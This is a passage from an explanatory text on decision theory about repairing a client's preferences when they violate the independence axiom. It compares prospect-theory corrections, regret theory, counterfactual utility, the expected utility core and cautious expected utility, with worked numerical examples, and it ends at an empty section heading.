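The 2007 experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues was a harder test of the correction, with five methods of measuring utility instead of two. Sixty-five economics students at the University of Murcia valued two states of ill health, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. They used one method per session, with at least a week between sessions. Three methods compared a sure outcome with a gamble, and the other two compared two gambles.

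If a theory is right, all five methods should yield the same utility. Under expected utility, the results differed by up to 0.39, and the methods with a sure outcome produced higher utilities. The table shows, for each theory, how many of the 60 comparisons between methods (ten for each combination of illness and duration) found a significant difference.

| Theory used to convert answers into utilities | Significant differences |
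|---|---|
| Expected utility, value proportional to years of life | 44 |
| Expected utility, curved value of years | 45 |
| Prospect theory, 1992 medians | 33 |
| Prospect theory, parameters fitted to these students | 15 |

The 1992 median parameters helped, but parameters estimated from the students helped much more. That comparison favours the estimated parameters, which had more freedom to match the data. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore also applied the students' median parameters to everyone and compared how well each theory fitted each person. Prospect theory with the students' medians fitted best for between 41% and 81% of students, depending on the illness and duration, while the version with the 1992 medians never fitted best for more than 16%. The students had weaker loss aversion and weaker probability weighting than the 1992 medians suggest.

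For an individual client, they advise combining several methods. If the client's answers disagree in the usual pattern, they prefer prospect theory with the median parameters from their sample to expected utility, even though this ignores a lot of variation between people. That variation matters for the common-ratio client, because switching between two plausible sets of parameters reversed the repair.

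The 1992 medians did worst on comparisons between two gambles. In one of these, students named the chance of full health that was as good as a 35% chance of living with the illness. The median answers were between 13% and 17%. Most studies find that people overweight probabilities in this range, but these students seem to have done so very little. If people weighted low chances correctly, an adviser could use such questions without correction. The client's answer of about 20% for S2 would then make v equal to 0.198/0.25, or 0.79, and the adviser would barely overturn S1. Bleichrodt and colleagues don't recommend this shortcut on their evidence alone, because it depends on their students weighting low chances less than other people do.

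In 2019, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema extended the health corrections by applying prospect theory without a fixed formula. But prospect theory may be the wrong model. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, conclude that the 1992 version does not explain the laboratory choices in their data nearly well enough. They favour rank-dependent utility, which has no loss aversion to remove. With the 1992 γ of 0.61, correcting the client's 0.94 for weighting alone gives a v of 0.77, compared with 0.73 when the adviser also corrects for loss aversion.

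### Measuring utility without the weights

An adviser can also choose questions in which the weights cancel. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, credit Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe with such a method, which they published in 1996 and called the tradeoff method. Take two prizes above 4,000, a large one, G, and a smaller one, g, and let a coin toss decide what the client gets. The client names the amount x₁ that makes these two options equally good:

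- G on heads, nothing on tails
- g on heads, x₁ on tails.

The adviser then replaces "nothing" in the first option with x₁, replaces x₁ in the second with a new unknown, x₂, and asks again. Heads always pays more than tails, so it has the same weight, w(0.5), in every option. The two answers mean that

[1 − w(0.5)] × [u(x₁) − u(0)] = w(0.5) × [u(G) − u(g)]

[1 − w(0.5)] × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = w(0.5) × [u(G) − u(g)]

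The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from nothing to x₁ adds as much utility as the step from x₁ to x₂. This is true for any value of w(0.5), so the adviser never has to estimate it.

Suppose the client's fourth answer is 4,000, so that each step is worth a quarter of the scale. If the client's utility is the amount to the power 0.54, the first three answers are roughly 310, 1,110 and 2,350. If the power is 0.88, they are roughly 830, 1,820 and 2,890. A straight line between the last two points puts v at 0.85 for the first client and 0.78 for the second, close to the true values of 0.856 and 0.776. The adviser can tell from these answers which of the two repairs to apply, without using the client's choices about sure things.

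In this method, each answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake carries through the whole series. The questions are also less natural than a choice between S1 and R1, and a client who finds them confusing may give answers no better than the ones they replace.

Wakker's *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts* summarises Prince, a 2021 method that also measures utility when people violate expected utility. Utility measured this way was closer to a straight line than economists had traditionally thought. A perfectly straight utility function makes v 0.75, so this evidence favours overturning S1 for a typical client. An adviser who took the client's answers about sure payments at face value would reach the opposite conclusion.

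### Whether there is a preference underneath

Better measurement would settle the value of v in the rank-dependent model, but it wouldn't show that the client would be better off following v. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the idea of recovering a consistent preference by removing psychological effects. They argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that only the inner agent is then entitled to say what the person wants. Economists who use this picture don't explain how the inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning would produce preferences that satisfy the axioms.

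They ask the reader to imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who is more likely to take the cream cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed. If Joe had Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but was otherwise unchanged, he may still be drawn to whichever cake is at the front, because this attraction was never a mistake in reasoning. The same could be true of the client's attitude to certainty, since some people who valued Oprea's riskless mirrors correctly still departed from expected utility when they valued lotteries.

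The 2001 proposal is more modest than this criticism might suggest. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, quotes Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker as saying that the existence of true preferences is controversial and that inconsistencies are due to the measuring instruments, not to irrational clients. They preferred that an interviewer review the conflicting answers with the client, and offered the correction for cases where this was impossible.

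Sugden himself objects to how the repair chooses which effects to remove. Expected utility allows for three influences on choice: how good the outcomes are, how likely they are, and a general dislike of risk. Prospect theory adds loss aversion and the distortion of probabilities. The repair treats the first three as the person's preference and the last two as bias, but psychology gives no basis for dividing them this way. In Tversky and Kahneman's own account, the weighting function and the value function are both curved because of diminishing sensitivity, the tendency to notice a change less the further it is from a reference point. An adviser who removes one curve as a bias should arguably remove the other. For modest sums, removing both leaves a nearly straight utility function, a v of about 0.75, and hardly any aversion to risk.

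Sugden thinks the method is easier to defend as what he calls regularisation. A health service has to divide its budget by some consistent standard, even though the people it serves don't have to be consistent. Its officials can adopt expected utility as a rule for their own decisions and stay as close to citizens' preferences as the rule permits, without claiming that anyone has made a mistake. An adviser with one client has less need of such a rule, because the client may be content to make each choice separately.

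Even an adviser who is sure that expected utility is the right standard has reason to hesitate before removing probability weighting. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, grants that standard and grants that prospect theory describes people accurately, but she doubts that the theory's utility function measures only how much a person values each outcome. If it does, she argues, maximising its expectation requires people to be neutral towards risk in pursuing what they value. Expected utility theory doesn't require this, because its axioms demand a consistent attitude to risk, which can be a very cautious one.

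Suppose the client actually values 3,000 at 0.856 of the value of 4,000. Under the repair, the client should then accept a 90% chance of 4,000 instead of a sure 3,000, because 0.90 exceeds 0.856. A client who refuses could still satisfy every axiom by always choosing as if v were 0.94. That would overturn only R2, which is closer to the smaller correction that Thoma prefers. On this argument, the high v fitted to the client's answers about sure things may include caution that the client is entitled to keep, so it is not necessarily inflated.

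Li, Li and Wakker (2013), in *If nudge cannot be applied*, reply to critics of such corrections with a case in which nobody can avoid deciding. You are responsible for a patient with poor eyesight who is temporarily unconscious. A treatment available only now has a 90% chance of restoring perfect vision, but otherwise causes blindness. Declining to choose leaves the patient untreated, so it amounts to choosing the status quo. Ten thousand similar patients have answered questions about how they value their present eyesight. Their probability equivalents imply an average value of 0.91, which favours not treating, while their certainty equivalents imply 0.85, which favours treatment.

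Li and colleagues would treat the patient, because the midpoint of the two figures, 0.88, is below 0.90. Treating would also lose only 0.01 if the true figure is 0.91, whereas not treating would lose 0.05 if it is 0.85. More controversially, they would still treat if the only information were the patient's earlier answer of 0.91, because studies consistently find that probability equivalents are too high. The 2001 formula with the 1992 medians would lower that answer to 0.67.

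The case shows that an analyst sometimes has to resolve an inconsistency for someone else, and that knowing how people's answers are usually biased helps. It doesn't show that the resolution recovers what the patient truly wants, and regularisation doesn't need that claim. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to violations of independence. The patients gave conflicting answers to what was in effect one question, so at least one must be wrong. The client's S1 and R2 are answers to different questions, and they conflict only if rationality requires independence, which is the point in dispute.

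The adviser can also explain the repair to the client. It recommends a 90% chance of 4,000 over a sure 3,000 because the client has been giving the last 10% of probability more than 10% of the weight. If the client understands this and still wants the sure 3,000, that is evidence that the weights were part of the preference, and the adviser should not remove them in choices that the client will never see.

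## Redescribing the outcomes to include regret

A client who understands the odds and still wants the sure 3,000 may care about more than money. If R1 loses, the client knows they could have had 3,000 for certain, whereas getting nothing from R2 was always likely. The two losses count as the same outcome only because the problem describes outcomes as sums of money. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, explored the possibility that expected utility theory appears to fail because money alone is not a sufficient description of the outcomes. The repair based on this idea adds regret to the descriptions of the outcomes and keeps all of the client's choices.

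### Splitting one outcome into two

As before, plain nothing has a utility of 0 and 4,000 has a utility of 1. If x is the utility of getting nothing after refusing a sure 3,000, the expected utility of R1 is 0.80 + 0.20x, and those of the other three lotteries are unchanged. Choosing R2 still requires v, the utility of 3,000, to be below 0.80, but choosing S1 now requires only that v > 0.80 + 0.20x. If v is 0.75, any x below −0.25 allows both choices, and the client satisfies independence over the redescribed outcomes.

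The client's other answers imply a much lower x. Indifference between a sure 3,000 and a 94% chance of 4,000 means v = 0.94 + 0.06x, so if v is 0.75, x is about −3.2. The client would have to dislike losing after refusing the 3,000 about three times as much as they would like winning 4,000. An adviser can ask the client whether that sounds right. If the client says it does, the adviser should take the 42% chance of 4,000 over the 50% chance of 3,000, because neither option is a sure thing and v is below 0.80.

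This version covers only refusals of a sure payment, but Kahneman and Tversky's subjects also violated independence when neither option was certain. A more general account has to compare any two payoffs.

### Regret theory

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published such an account in 1982, the same year as Bell. In regret theory, a person compares what each option would pay in the same circumstances. Suppose that case i has probability pᵢ, and that in this case option f pays fᵢ and option g pays gᵢ. The person prefers f to g when

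p₁Q(u(f₁) − u(g₁)) + … + pₙQ(u(fₙ) − u(gₙ)) > 0

The function Q turns a difference in utility into a net advantage, which includes the better payoff and the regret avoided. A disadvantage counts as much as an equal advantage, so Q(−d) = −Q(d), and cases where both options pay the same add nothing. If Q is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility. Regret aversion means Q curves upwards for positive differences, so one large difference matters more than two differences half its size.

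For a person with v = 0.75 whose Q is the square of the difference, an advantage of 4,000 over 3,000 counts as 0.25², or 0.0625, 3,000 over nothing counts as 0.5625, and 4,000 over nothing counts as 1. This person's choice between S2 and R2 depends on whether the two lotteries use separate draws or the same hundred tickets, with R2 winning on tickets 1 to 20 and S2 on tickets 1 to 25.

| Choice | Chance | Safer option pays | Riskier option pays | Advantage of safer | Advantage of riskier |
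|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 or R1 | 0.80 | 3,000 | 4,000 | | 0.0500 |
| | 0.20 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1125 | |
| **Total** | | | | **0.1125** | **0.0500** |
| S2 or R2, separate draws | 0.05 | 3,000 | 4,000 | | 0.0031 |
| | 0.20 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1125 | |
| | 0.15 | 0 | 4,000 | | 0.1500 |
| | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Total** | | | | **0.1125** | **0.1531** |
| S2 or R2, same tickets | 0.20 | 3,000 | 4,000 | | 0.0125 |
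| | 0.05 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.0281 | |
| | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Total** | | | | **0.0281** | **0.0125** |

The person picks S1 in the first problem and, with separate draws, R2 in the second. Separate draws create a 15% chance that R2 pays 4,000 while S2 pays nothing, and the prospect of missing that win makes S2 unattractive. When both lotteries use the same tickets, R2 wins only if S2 does too. Every term is then a quarter of its value in the first problem, so the person picks S2 and the violation disappears. Whatever v and Q are, a person who follows regret theory and picks S1 must also pick S2 when the tickets are the same.

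The example client fits the squared version with a v of about 0.80. Assuming separate draws for S2 and R2, it reproduces all three choices and an indifference at 94%. But the adviser has to know how the lotteries are connected. Offered a 50% chance of 3,000 or a 42% chance of 4,000, this client would choose the chance of 4,000 if the draws are separate, but the chance of 3,000 if the 42 tickets that win 4,000 are among the 50 that win 3,000.

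### Independence over received and forgone payoffs

Whether this client violates independence depends on what counts as an outcome. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) define an outcome as the chosen option together with what every option would have paid. A counterfactual utility function assigns a number to each such outcome. They show that a preference over lotteries on these outcomes satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly when the expected value of some counterfactual utility function represents it. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applied to a larger set of outcomes.

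Their treatment of the common-ratio problem shows how including regret changes the mixtures. When outcomes are only amounts of money, a quarter of R2 is R1, a quarter of S2 is S1, and the rest is the same in both. If outcomes also include forgone payoffs and the lotteries are drawn separately, R1 offers an 80% chance of receiving 4,000 while forgoing 3,000, but R2 offers only a 5% chance of that outcome. R2 can therefore contain no more than a sixteenth of R1. S2 likewise contains a sixteenth of S1, but the remaining parts of R2 and S2 no longer match. The rest of R2 includes a chance of receiving 4,000 and forgoing nothing, while the rest of S2 includes a chance of receiving nothing and forgoing 4,000. Independence applies only to mixtures with the same third lottery, so it doesn't connect the client's choice between R1 and S1 to the choice between R2 and S2.

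When the same tickets decide both options, the client has a remaining 75% chance of receiving nothing and forgoing nothing, whichever option they pick. If the client doesn't care which option led to that result, independence applies again and requires a client who prefers S1 to prefer S2 as well.

Koch and colleagues also reproduce the usual choices with a formula of Bell's, in which utility is the money received plus 1 − exp(−λr), where r is the amount received minus the amount forgone. They report that the formula works with separate draws when λ is 0.003 or more. But at 0.003, getting nothing when the other option paid 4,000 dollars is as bad as losing about 160,000 dollars without regret. A λ of about 0.0023 would be enough to produce the pattern, though the equivalent loss would still be about 10,000 dollars. The example shows that S1 and R2 can be consistent, but regret this large is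 hard to believe.

### Transitivity and other losses

Regret theory gives up transitivity over plain lotteries. Suppose one of three equally likely tickets decides what these options pay:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Y | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Z | 4,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

X, Y and Z are identical as plain lotteries. But the person with v = 0.75 and squared regret prefers X to Y, because X's advantage of 1 on ticket 3 outweighs its disadvantages of 0.5625 and 0.0625 on the other two. By the same calculation, the person prefers Y to Z and Z to X. These preferences are strict, so the person would pay a small fee for each exchange.

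Even mild regret can produce a cycle. Koch and colleagues restate a result from earlier work on regret: pairwise choices are transitive for all lotteries, however the payoffs are correlated, only if the forgone payoff has no effect on choice. They don't regard the cycle as incoherent, because receiving X's payoff while forgoing Y's is a different outcome from receiving it while forgoing Z's. The preference is transitive over this larger set of outcomes, but that does little to help an adviser who has to say which of X, Y and Z is best.

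The adviser could instead compare each payoff with those of every option on a fixed list. This makes the choices transitive, but the client's preference between two options can then depend on a third option that the client cannot choose. In one example, a person prefers a sure prize to a 50% chance of it when the third option has a 25% chance of winning, but prefers the 50% chance when the third option has a 75% chance of winning.

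A preference can be consistent over the larger outcomes without being sensible. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagined someone choosing between a 5/6 and a 6/7 chance of surviving Russian roulette. In this person's utility function, surviving with the safer gun counts for half as much if the other gun would have killed them. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the more dangerous gun has the higher expected utility. Koch and colleagues reply that the same utility function could suit a judge deciding whether to impose cash bail, who may think it worse to cause a new offence through detention than to fail to prevent one. Both preferences satisfy the axioms, so the adviser needs some other way to decide whether a forgone outcome deserves weight.

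### Whether redescription can excuse any choice

Redescription seems to make expected utility theory impossible to refute. If the description of an outcome includes the option that produced it, no two options share an outcome. Anyone can then assign utilities that match any ranking of the options, even one that puts a sure 3,000 above a sure 4,000. Such utilities are useless to a learner, who cannot use one choice to predict the next.

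Regret theory has less freedom than this to fit people's choices. With prizes of nothing, 3,000 and 4,000, only three differences in utility matter. Since the scale of Q is arbitrary, two numbers determine every choice between lotteries over these prizes. Whatever those two numbers are, the theory predicts that on shared tickets a person who picks S1 will also pick S2, so it is false of anyone who persistently picks S1 and R2 on shared tickets.

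The philosopher John Broome proposed a more general limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The difference between winning on an odd-numbered ticket and winning on an even-numbered one would usually fail this test. Regret seems to pass when the client would actually feel it, since someone who wins nothing and lies awake regretting that they turned down 3,000 is worse off than someone who wins nothing and has no regrets. It is less clear that regret passes when the client will never find out what the other lottery paid.

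Broome's requirement blocks the trivial redescriptions, but it makes the description of outcomes depend on a judgement about what is rational. Choices alone can then no longer show that anyone has broken the axiom. A client might feel no regret and still say that certainty is worth having for its own sake. To apply the requirement, the adviser has to decide whether it is rational to care about certainty in that way, which is what Allais and Savage disagreed about.

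Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that redescription can accommodate all the preferences that Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) sets out the method. Each pair of an outcome and an act gets its own utility, which is the outcome's ordinary utility multiplied by its weight in the act and divided by its probability. With the weights used earlier for the client (γ = 0.74), 4,000 has a probability of 0.80 in R1 but a weight of 0.700, so its new utility there is 0.700/0.80, or 0.875. In R2 it is 0.251/0.20, or about 1.26. The expected values under the true probabilities are then the old weighted values of 0.700 and 0.251, so none of the client's choices change.

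Buchak had objected that redescriptions leave the utilities either too loosely fixed or inconsistent. Pettigrew avoids this by tying the new utilities to a single attitude to risk and grouping outcomes with equal utility before calculating their weights. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (2015), Buchak accepts that the resulting assignment is consistent. She had also objected that utilities should attach to a person's ends and not to the acts used to achieve them. Pettigrew answers with a case from Bernard Williams. It can be reasonable to think a death is worse if you do the killing yourself, so people already care how an outcome comes about.

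Her new objection concerns the zero of the utility scale. Adding the same amount to every ordinary utility shouldn't matter, but it can change how the new utilities rank the outcomes. On the client's current scale, winning 4,000 through R1 has a new utility of 0.875, higher than the sure 3,000's 0.856. Adding 1 to every ordinary utility changes these figures to 1.75 and 1.856, so the sure 3,000 ranks higher, although the client's preferences between lotteries are the same. In Buchak's own example, the best prize in a gamble ranks last, in the middle or first depending on where the zero is.

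This is a serious objection to treating the new utilities as a measure of how much the client cares about each outcome. To avoid it, Pettigrew would need a reason for preferring one zero point to the others. The dispute hardly matters for advice, because the redescribed theory recommends the same choices as the original weights. An adviser who uses it keeps the client's attitude to risk under a different name. Regret theory, by contrast, makes new predictions, because an experimenter can change the forgone payoffs while leaving each lottery unchanged.

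### Whether correlation changes choices

Many early experiments seemed to support these predictions, and some observed cycles like the one above. Sugden and Chris Starmer found in 1993 that a different effect, event-splitting, could explain a substantial part of this support. People tend to give a chance more weight when they see it as two smaller chances. In the plainest ticket table for separate draws, R2's win appears in two columns, one for the 5 tickets on which S2 also wins and one for the 15 on which it doesn't. With shared tickets, R2's win appears in only one column. S2's win appears in two columns in both tables, so a shift towards S2 could come from the layout alone.

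Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, chose their questions to avoid event-splitting. They first measured utility by the tradeoff method, which works under both regret theory and prospect theory, and then measured Q. Of the 82 Rotterdam students who took part, the analysis excluded 16 for extreme risk aversion and 10 for choosing plainly worse options, leaving 56. Q curved upwards for 30 of them, curved downwards for 12 and was mixed for 14. The table compares the values of Q based on the median answers with a straight line and with the square used above.

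| Difference in utility | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured Q | 1 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 3.18 | 4.33 |
| Straight line (no regret) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Square | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |

The measured function is much flatter than the square, and it bends the wrong way for small differences. If we join its points with straight lines and assume separate draws, it produces S1 and R2 only when v is between about 0.83 and 0.85, compared with 0.67 to 0.87 for the square. It also can't reproduce the example client's choices, because the client's answer of 94% would put v near 0.95 and lead to S2. However, the students' prizes ranged only from 200 to 1,220 euros, and regret might grow faster with larger sums.

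The theory also failed one consistency check. A different question should have given the same Q for a difference of 2/5, but it gave about 2.8 instead of 1.5. Regret theory with a single Q therefore did not fully describe how these students chose, even if many of them did dislike large regrets.

The Bonn experiment by Herweg and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that regret explains violations of branch independence. Under regret theory, a payment that both options share on the same tickets cancels out, so seeing which payments go together should remove the violations. In the experiment, it barely changed how often people defended them.

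An adviser can test one client directly with two tables. In this one, S2 and R2 win together as often as they would with separate draws:

| Option | Tickets 1–5 | 6–15 | 16–25 | 26–40 | 41–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |

In this one, R2 wins only when S2 does:

| Option | Tickets 1–5 | 6–20 | 21–25 | 26–40 | 41–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
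| S2 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each payoff fills the same number of columns in both tables, so event-splitting should have little effect. A client moved by regret picks R2 from the table with separate wins and S2 from the other. If the client does this repeatedly, a learner has grounds to include regret in its model. If the client picks R2 from both tables, regret does not explain the appeal of S1, and the learner would do better to model probability weighting or a taste for certainty.

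Even a client who passes this test needs a model of regret only in decisions where the learner knows how the options' payoffs are related and the client expects to find out how the rejected option would have turned out. An investor choosing between two listed funds can look up both results later. A patient who takes one treatment never sees what the other would have done, and records of past patients don't show it either. Koch and colleagues point out that such records can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each option's result. With two options, a utility of that form always recommends the same choice as some ordinary utility, so the records don't contain the information needed to model the patient's regret.

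## Keeping only the rankings that survive every mixture

The client prefers S1 to R1, but the preference reverses once both are mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. An adviser who has no good reason to overturn the preference for S1 rather than the one for R2 can decline to overturn either. The most cautious repair is to stop relying on both, and to keep one lottery above another only if the client would still prefer it after mixing both, in any proportion, with any third lottery. The resulting ranking satisfies independence but leaves some pairs unranked.

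### The largest part that satisfies independence

Let L ≽ M be the client's own preference and L ≽* M the repaired one. Then L ≽* M if and only if

αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N for every lottery N and every α above 0 and up to 1.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci call this relation the expected utility core in *Stochastic Dominance Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (2015). Cerreia-Vioglio first studied the relation for choices under risk in 2009.

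Setting α to 1 shows that the core contains only rankings the client already has. Mixing preserves these rankings, because a mixture of a mixture of L is also a mixture of L with some third lottery, which the definition already covers. The core is the largest part of the client's preference with this property. Suppose another part satisfies independence and ranks L above M. It then also ranks every mixture of L above the matching mixture of M. The client shares all these rankings, so L ≽* M.

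The independence axiom also applies in reverse, so a ranking of two mixtures that share a lottery must also hold between the lotteries they don't share. *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions* (Ok and Weaver, 2021) shows that the core meets this requirement if the client's preference is continuous. Suppose the core ranks a mixture of L and N against a mixture of M and N, where N has a share of t in each. Combining these mixtures with L and M gives two new mixtures that the core ranks the same way, in which N's share is only t/(2 − t). Repeating this step reduces a share of 75% to 60%, then to 43%, and continuity extends the ranking to a share of zero, where only L and M remain. The core therefore ranks S2 and R2 only if it ranks S1 and R1 the same way. The client's preferences in the two pairs are opposite, so the core ranks neither pair.

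### A set of utility functions that must agree

No single utility function can represent a preference with gaps, but a set of them can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a reflexive and transitive preference over lotteries satisfies independence and continuity exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

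L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

The theorem requires the set of prizes to be compact, which for money means a closed range between a lowest and a highest amount. Two lotteries are unranked when the functions disagree about which is better.

The proof uses the fact that, under independence, whether L is better than M depends only on the direction of the difference between their probabilities. The directions that count as improvements form a convex cone, which continuity makes closed. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space contains the changes that do not lower the expected value of one utility function. Adding constant functions to U, or positive multiples or weighted sums of functions already in it, does not change the ranking. Apart from such additions and their limits, U is unique.

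The client's lotteries have three prizes, so each utility function in the set is determined by a single number, v, the utility of 3,000. The earlier repairs each picked one value of v, but this one keeps every value that fits the client's preferences in at least one mixture.

### What the core leaves of the client's preferences

Take 3,000 for sure and 4,000 with probability p, and multiply both chances of winning by the same factor. Under expected utility the p that makes the client indifferent would stay the same. With the weighting parameters fitted to the client earlier (a power of 0.54 and γ = 0.74), it moves:

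| Both chances multiplied by | p at which the client is indifferent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 |

For any p between about 0.79 and 0.94, the client prefers the 3,000 at some scales and the 4,000 at others, so the repair doesn't rank them. R1, with p at 0.80, is just inside this range, and the 90% chance of 4,000 that the client turned down in the third recorded choice is also inside it. The repair neither reverses nor confirms any of the three choices. It also doesn't rank the 50% chance of 3,000 against the 42% chance of 4,000, because 0.42/0.50 is 0.84, which is within the range.

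Scaling down only mixes the options with a chance of getting nothing, but the definition requires a ranking to survive mixing with any third lottery. Two examples show how other mixtures widen the gap. In each, the client has a 10% chance of getting the option being compared.

- The remaining 90% consists of a 50% chance of 3,000 and a 40% chance of nothing. The client would rather fill the 10% with a 75% chance of 4,000 than with a sure 3,000 (0.466 against 0.462 in weighted value).
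- The remaining 90% consists of a 50% chance of 4,000 and a 40% chance of 3,000. The client would rather fill the 10% with a sure 3,000 than with a 98% chance of 4,000 (0.924 against 0.922).

When the client compares the options on their own, both preferences reverse. The repair therefore gives no ranking over a range that starts at 0.75 or lower and extends to at least 0.98.

To find the full range, we can use the main theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci. For a smooth preference, the set U consists of its local utilities, an idea that the economist Mark Machina introduced in 1982. A local utility is the expected-utility function that best approximates the preference for small changes around a given lottery. Suppose that lottery pays at least 3,000 with probability a and pays 4,000 with probability b. For a client who follows rank-dependent utility, the local value of 3,000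 is

v w′(a) / [v w′(a) + (1 − v) w′(b)]

where w′ is the slope of the weighting function. The slope of the client's function grows without limit near 0 and near 1. When b is close to 0 and a is not close to either end, the local value approaches 0. When a is close to 1 and b is in the middle, it approaches 1. So the set contains every v between 0 and 1, and the repair is silent for every p between 0 and 1. It keeps only the rankings where one lottery offers at least as good a chance of 3,000 or more, and at least as good a chance of 4,000, as the other. Any adviser could have worked those out without asking the client anything.

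That result depends on a feature of the formula that no finite set of answers could confirm. For small changes around lotteries where a and b are both between 5% and 95%, the local values run from about 0.75 to 0.93. An adviser might reasonably require agreement only among values of v between 0.75 and 0.94. The resulting preference satisfies independence, since every function in the set does, but it is no longer strictly part of the client's own preference and would contradict it in some extreme mixtures.

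The size of the gap also depends on why the client violates independence. In *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, Principi (2026) proposes that people subtract a penalty for complexity when they value a lottery. For money, the penalty is proportional to the average distance between the lottery's outcomes and its median. For example, a client might value money in proportion to the amount, with 4,000 worth 1, and subtract half the average distance on the same scale. This client would value S1 at 0.75 and R1 at 0.70, but R2 at 0.100 and S2 at 0.094, and so would choose S1 and R2. The client's local values of 3,000 all lie between 0.75 and 0.90, and the core leaves the options unranked only when p is in that range.

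### Filling the gaps with caution

An adviser usually has to recommend something, even when the repaired preference is silent. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, study one way of filling the gaps: when in doubt between a lottery and a sure payment, take the sure payment. They prove that every incomplete preference satisfying independence, a continuity condition and a preference for more money has exactly one completion that follows this rule and gives every lottery a certainty equivalent. If U is the set of functions behind the incomplete preference, the value of a lottery L in the completed one is

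V(L) = the lowest certainty equivalent of L under any u in U.

This is cautious expected utility. For the example client, two utility functions are enough. The first rises in a straight line to 0.94 at 3,000, then in a flatter line to 1 at 4,000. The second is the amount raised to the power 0.82, which puts v at 0.79. The table gives the certainty equivalents.

| Lottery | With v = 0.94 | With v = 0.79 | Lower of the two |
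|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure (S1) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 with probability 0.80 (R1) | 2,553 | 3,047 | 2,553 |
| 3,000 with probability 0.25 (S2) | 750 | 553 | 553 |
| 4,000 with probability 0.20 (R2) | 638 | 562 | 562 |
| 3,000 with probability 0.50 | 1,500 | 1,288 | 1,288 |
| 4,000 with probability 0.42 | 1,340 | 1,389 | 1,340 |

Each function satisfies independence on its own. The first favours S1 and S2, and the second favours R1 and R2. But the cautious rule uses the first function to value R1 and the second to value S2 and R2, so it chooses S1 and R2. A sure 3,000 is worth 3,000 under any function, so caution never lowers its value. The two functions also reproduce the client's refusal of a 90% chance of 4,000, the indifference at 94%, and the preference for a 42% chance of 4,000 over a 50% chance of 3,000.

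The cautious rule therefore brings back the violation that the repair removed. This makes it a good description of the client, who might weight outcomes by their stated probabilities but be unsure how much 3,000 is worth, and so might choose S1 to be safe. But an adviser who wants advice that satisfies independence can't use the rule.

Cautious expected utility replaces independence with a weaker axiom, negative certainty independence. If a person prefers a lottery to a sure payment, they must still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. Mixing removes the payment's certainty, so someone who rejected the payment when it was certain shouldn't choose it afterwards. The axiom allows S1 with R2 but rules out R1 with S2. The model restricts preferences only because U is limited to expected-utility functions. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) shows that if the set may contain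 other kinds of preference, every preference that favours more money and has certainty equivalents counts as cautious.

The evidence that Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva review is mostly favourable. In an experiment John Conlisk published in 1989, about 50% of people violated expected utility when one option was certain, compared with about 32% when every option could pay any of the prizes. Violations are also rarer when the sums are small. Rank-dependent utility has trouble explaining this, since its weights depend on the order of the prizes, not their size. However, some experiments found the reverse effect, which the axiom rules out. As of 2015, the three knew of no comprehensive test of the axiom itself.

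Caution and probability weighting predict different choices for one client. Rank-dependent utility satisfies negative certainty independence only when it reduces to expected utility, and the second mixture above shows a violation. The weighting model predicts the client will prefer a 98% chance of 4,000 to a sure 3,000, but prefer the 3,000 when both options are mixed. A cautious client would prefer the 98% chance both times. The adviser can ask about both pairs, though the client may struggle to notice the 0.2% chance of getting nothing in the mixture.

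### Deciding where the repair is silent

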